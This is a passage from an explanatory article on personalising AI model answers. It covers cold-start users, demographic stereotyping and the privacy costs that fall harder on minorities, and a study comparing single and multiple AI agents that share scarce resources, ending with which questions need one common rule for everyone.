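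New users have no history, so the personalised model in *PRISM-X* gives them a generic code learned from everyone, which probably suits the majority best. The obvious solution is to ask people what they like, and even a little information may help a lot. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the first example of an answer the user had liked helped more than the second.

### Stereotypes and privacy

In the earlier example where 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A, a system that gives each group its more popular answer gives 40% of each group the answer they didn't prefer. Better labels won't fix this, because the labels are correct. In *PRISM-X*, models that received only a person's demographics scored 52 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for those that also received a summary of the person's preferences and 65 for personalised fine-tuning. The prompted models also gave shorter answers,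 which explains part of their low ratings. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out. Learning from a person's own choices avoids demographic labels but needs more data about that person.

Collecting that data reduces people's privacy, and minorities may lose more of it. A majority member who reveals nothing still gets a default that suits most people like them, while a minority member may have to disclose their religion or politics to get equally good answers. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences at 74 out of 100, and of methods that infer them from sources such as chat history at 53. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping data on users' own devices or adding random noise to hide individuals, but noise would probably obscure a small group's preferences more than a large group's.

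### One answer for everybody

Some answers affect people other than the person who asked. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one AI agent serving several users with a separate agent for each user, when the users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With a shared computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. Separate agents did worse for the group in all four settings.

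The study tested coordination between agents, not reward models, and much of the loss was avoidable. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight users outperform the single agent. But the budget was too small to cover every job, so even perfect coordination would leave some work undone, and personalisation likewise can't satisfy two people who need the same appointment.

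Other questions need the same rule for every group. If one group wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon and another doesn't, giving each group its own policy won't protect the second group from the first. Wang and colleagues say consistent behaviour may also be better for factual information, and warn that tailoring answers on matters of opinion could leave people with fewer shared sources of information.

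A developer could personalise style and set common rules separately, much as Coyne proposes different annotation processes for different tasks. The majority could then lose only on questions where people have to share an answer. Coyne leaves open how to settle value conflicts on those questions, and notes that they raise the choice between the three views of annotators again. Someone must also decide which questions need a common answer, and a group with that power could turn its own tastes into rules for everyone else.
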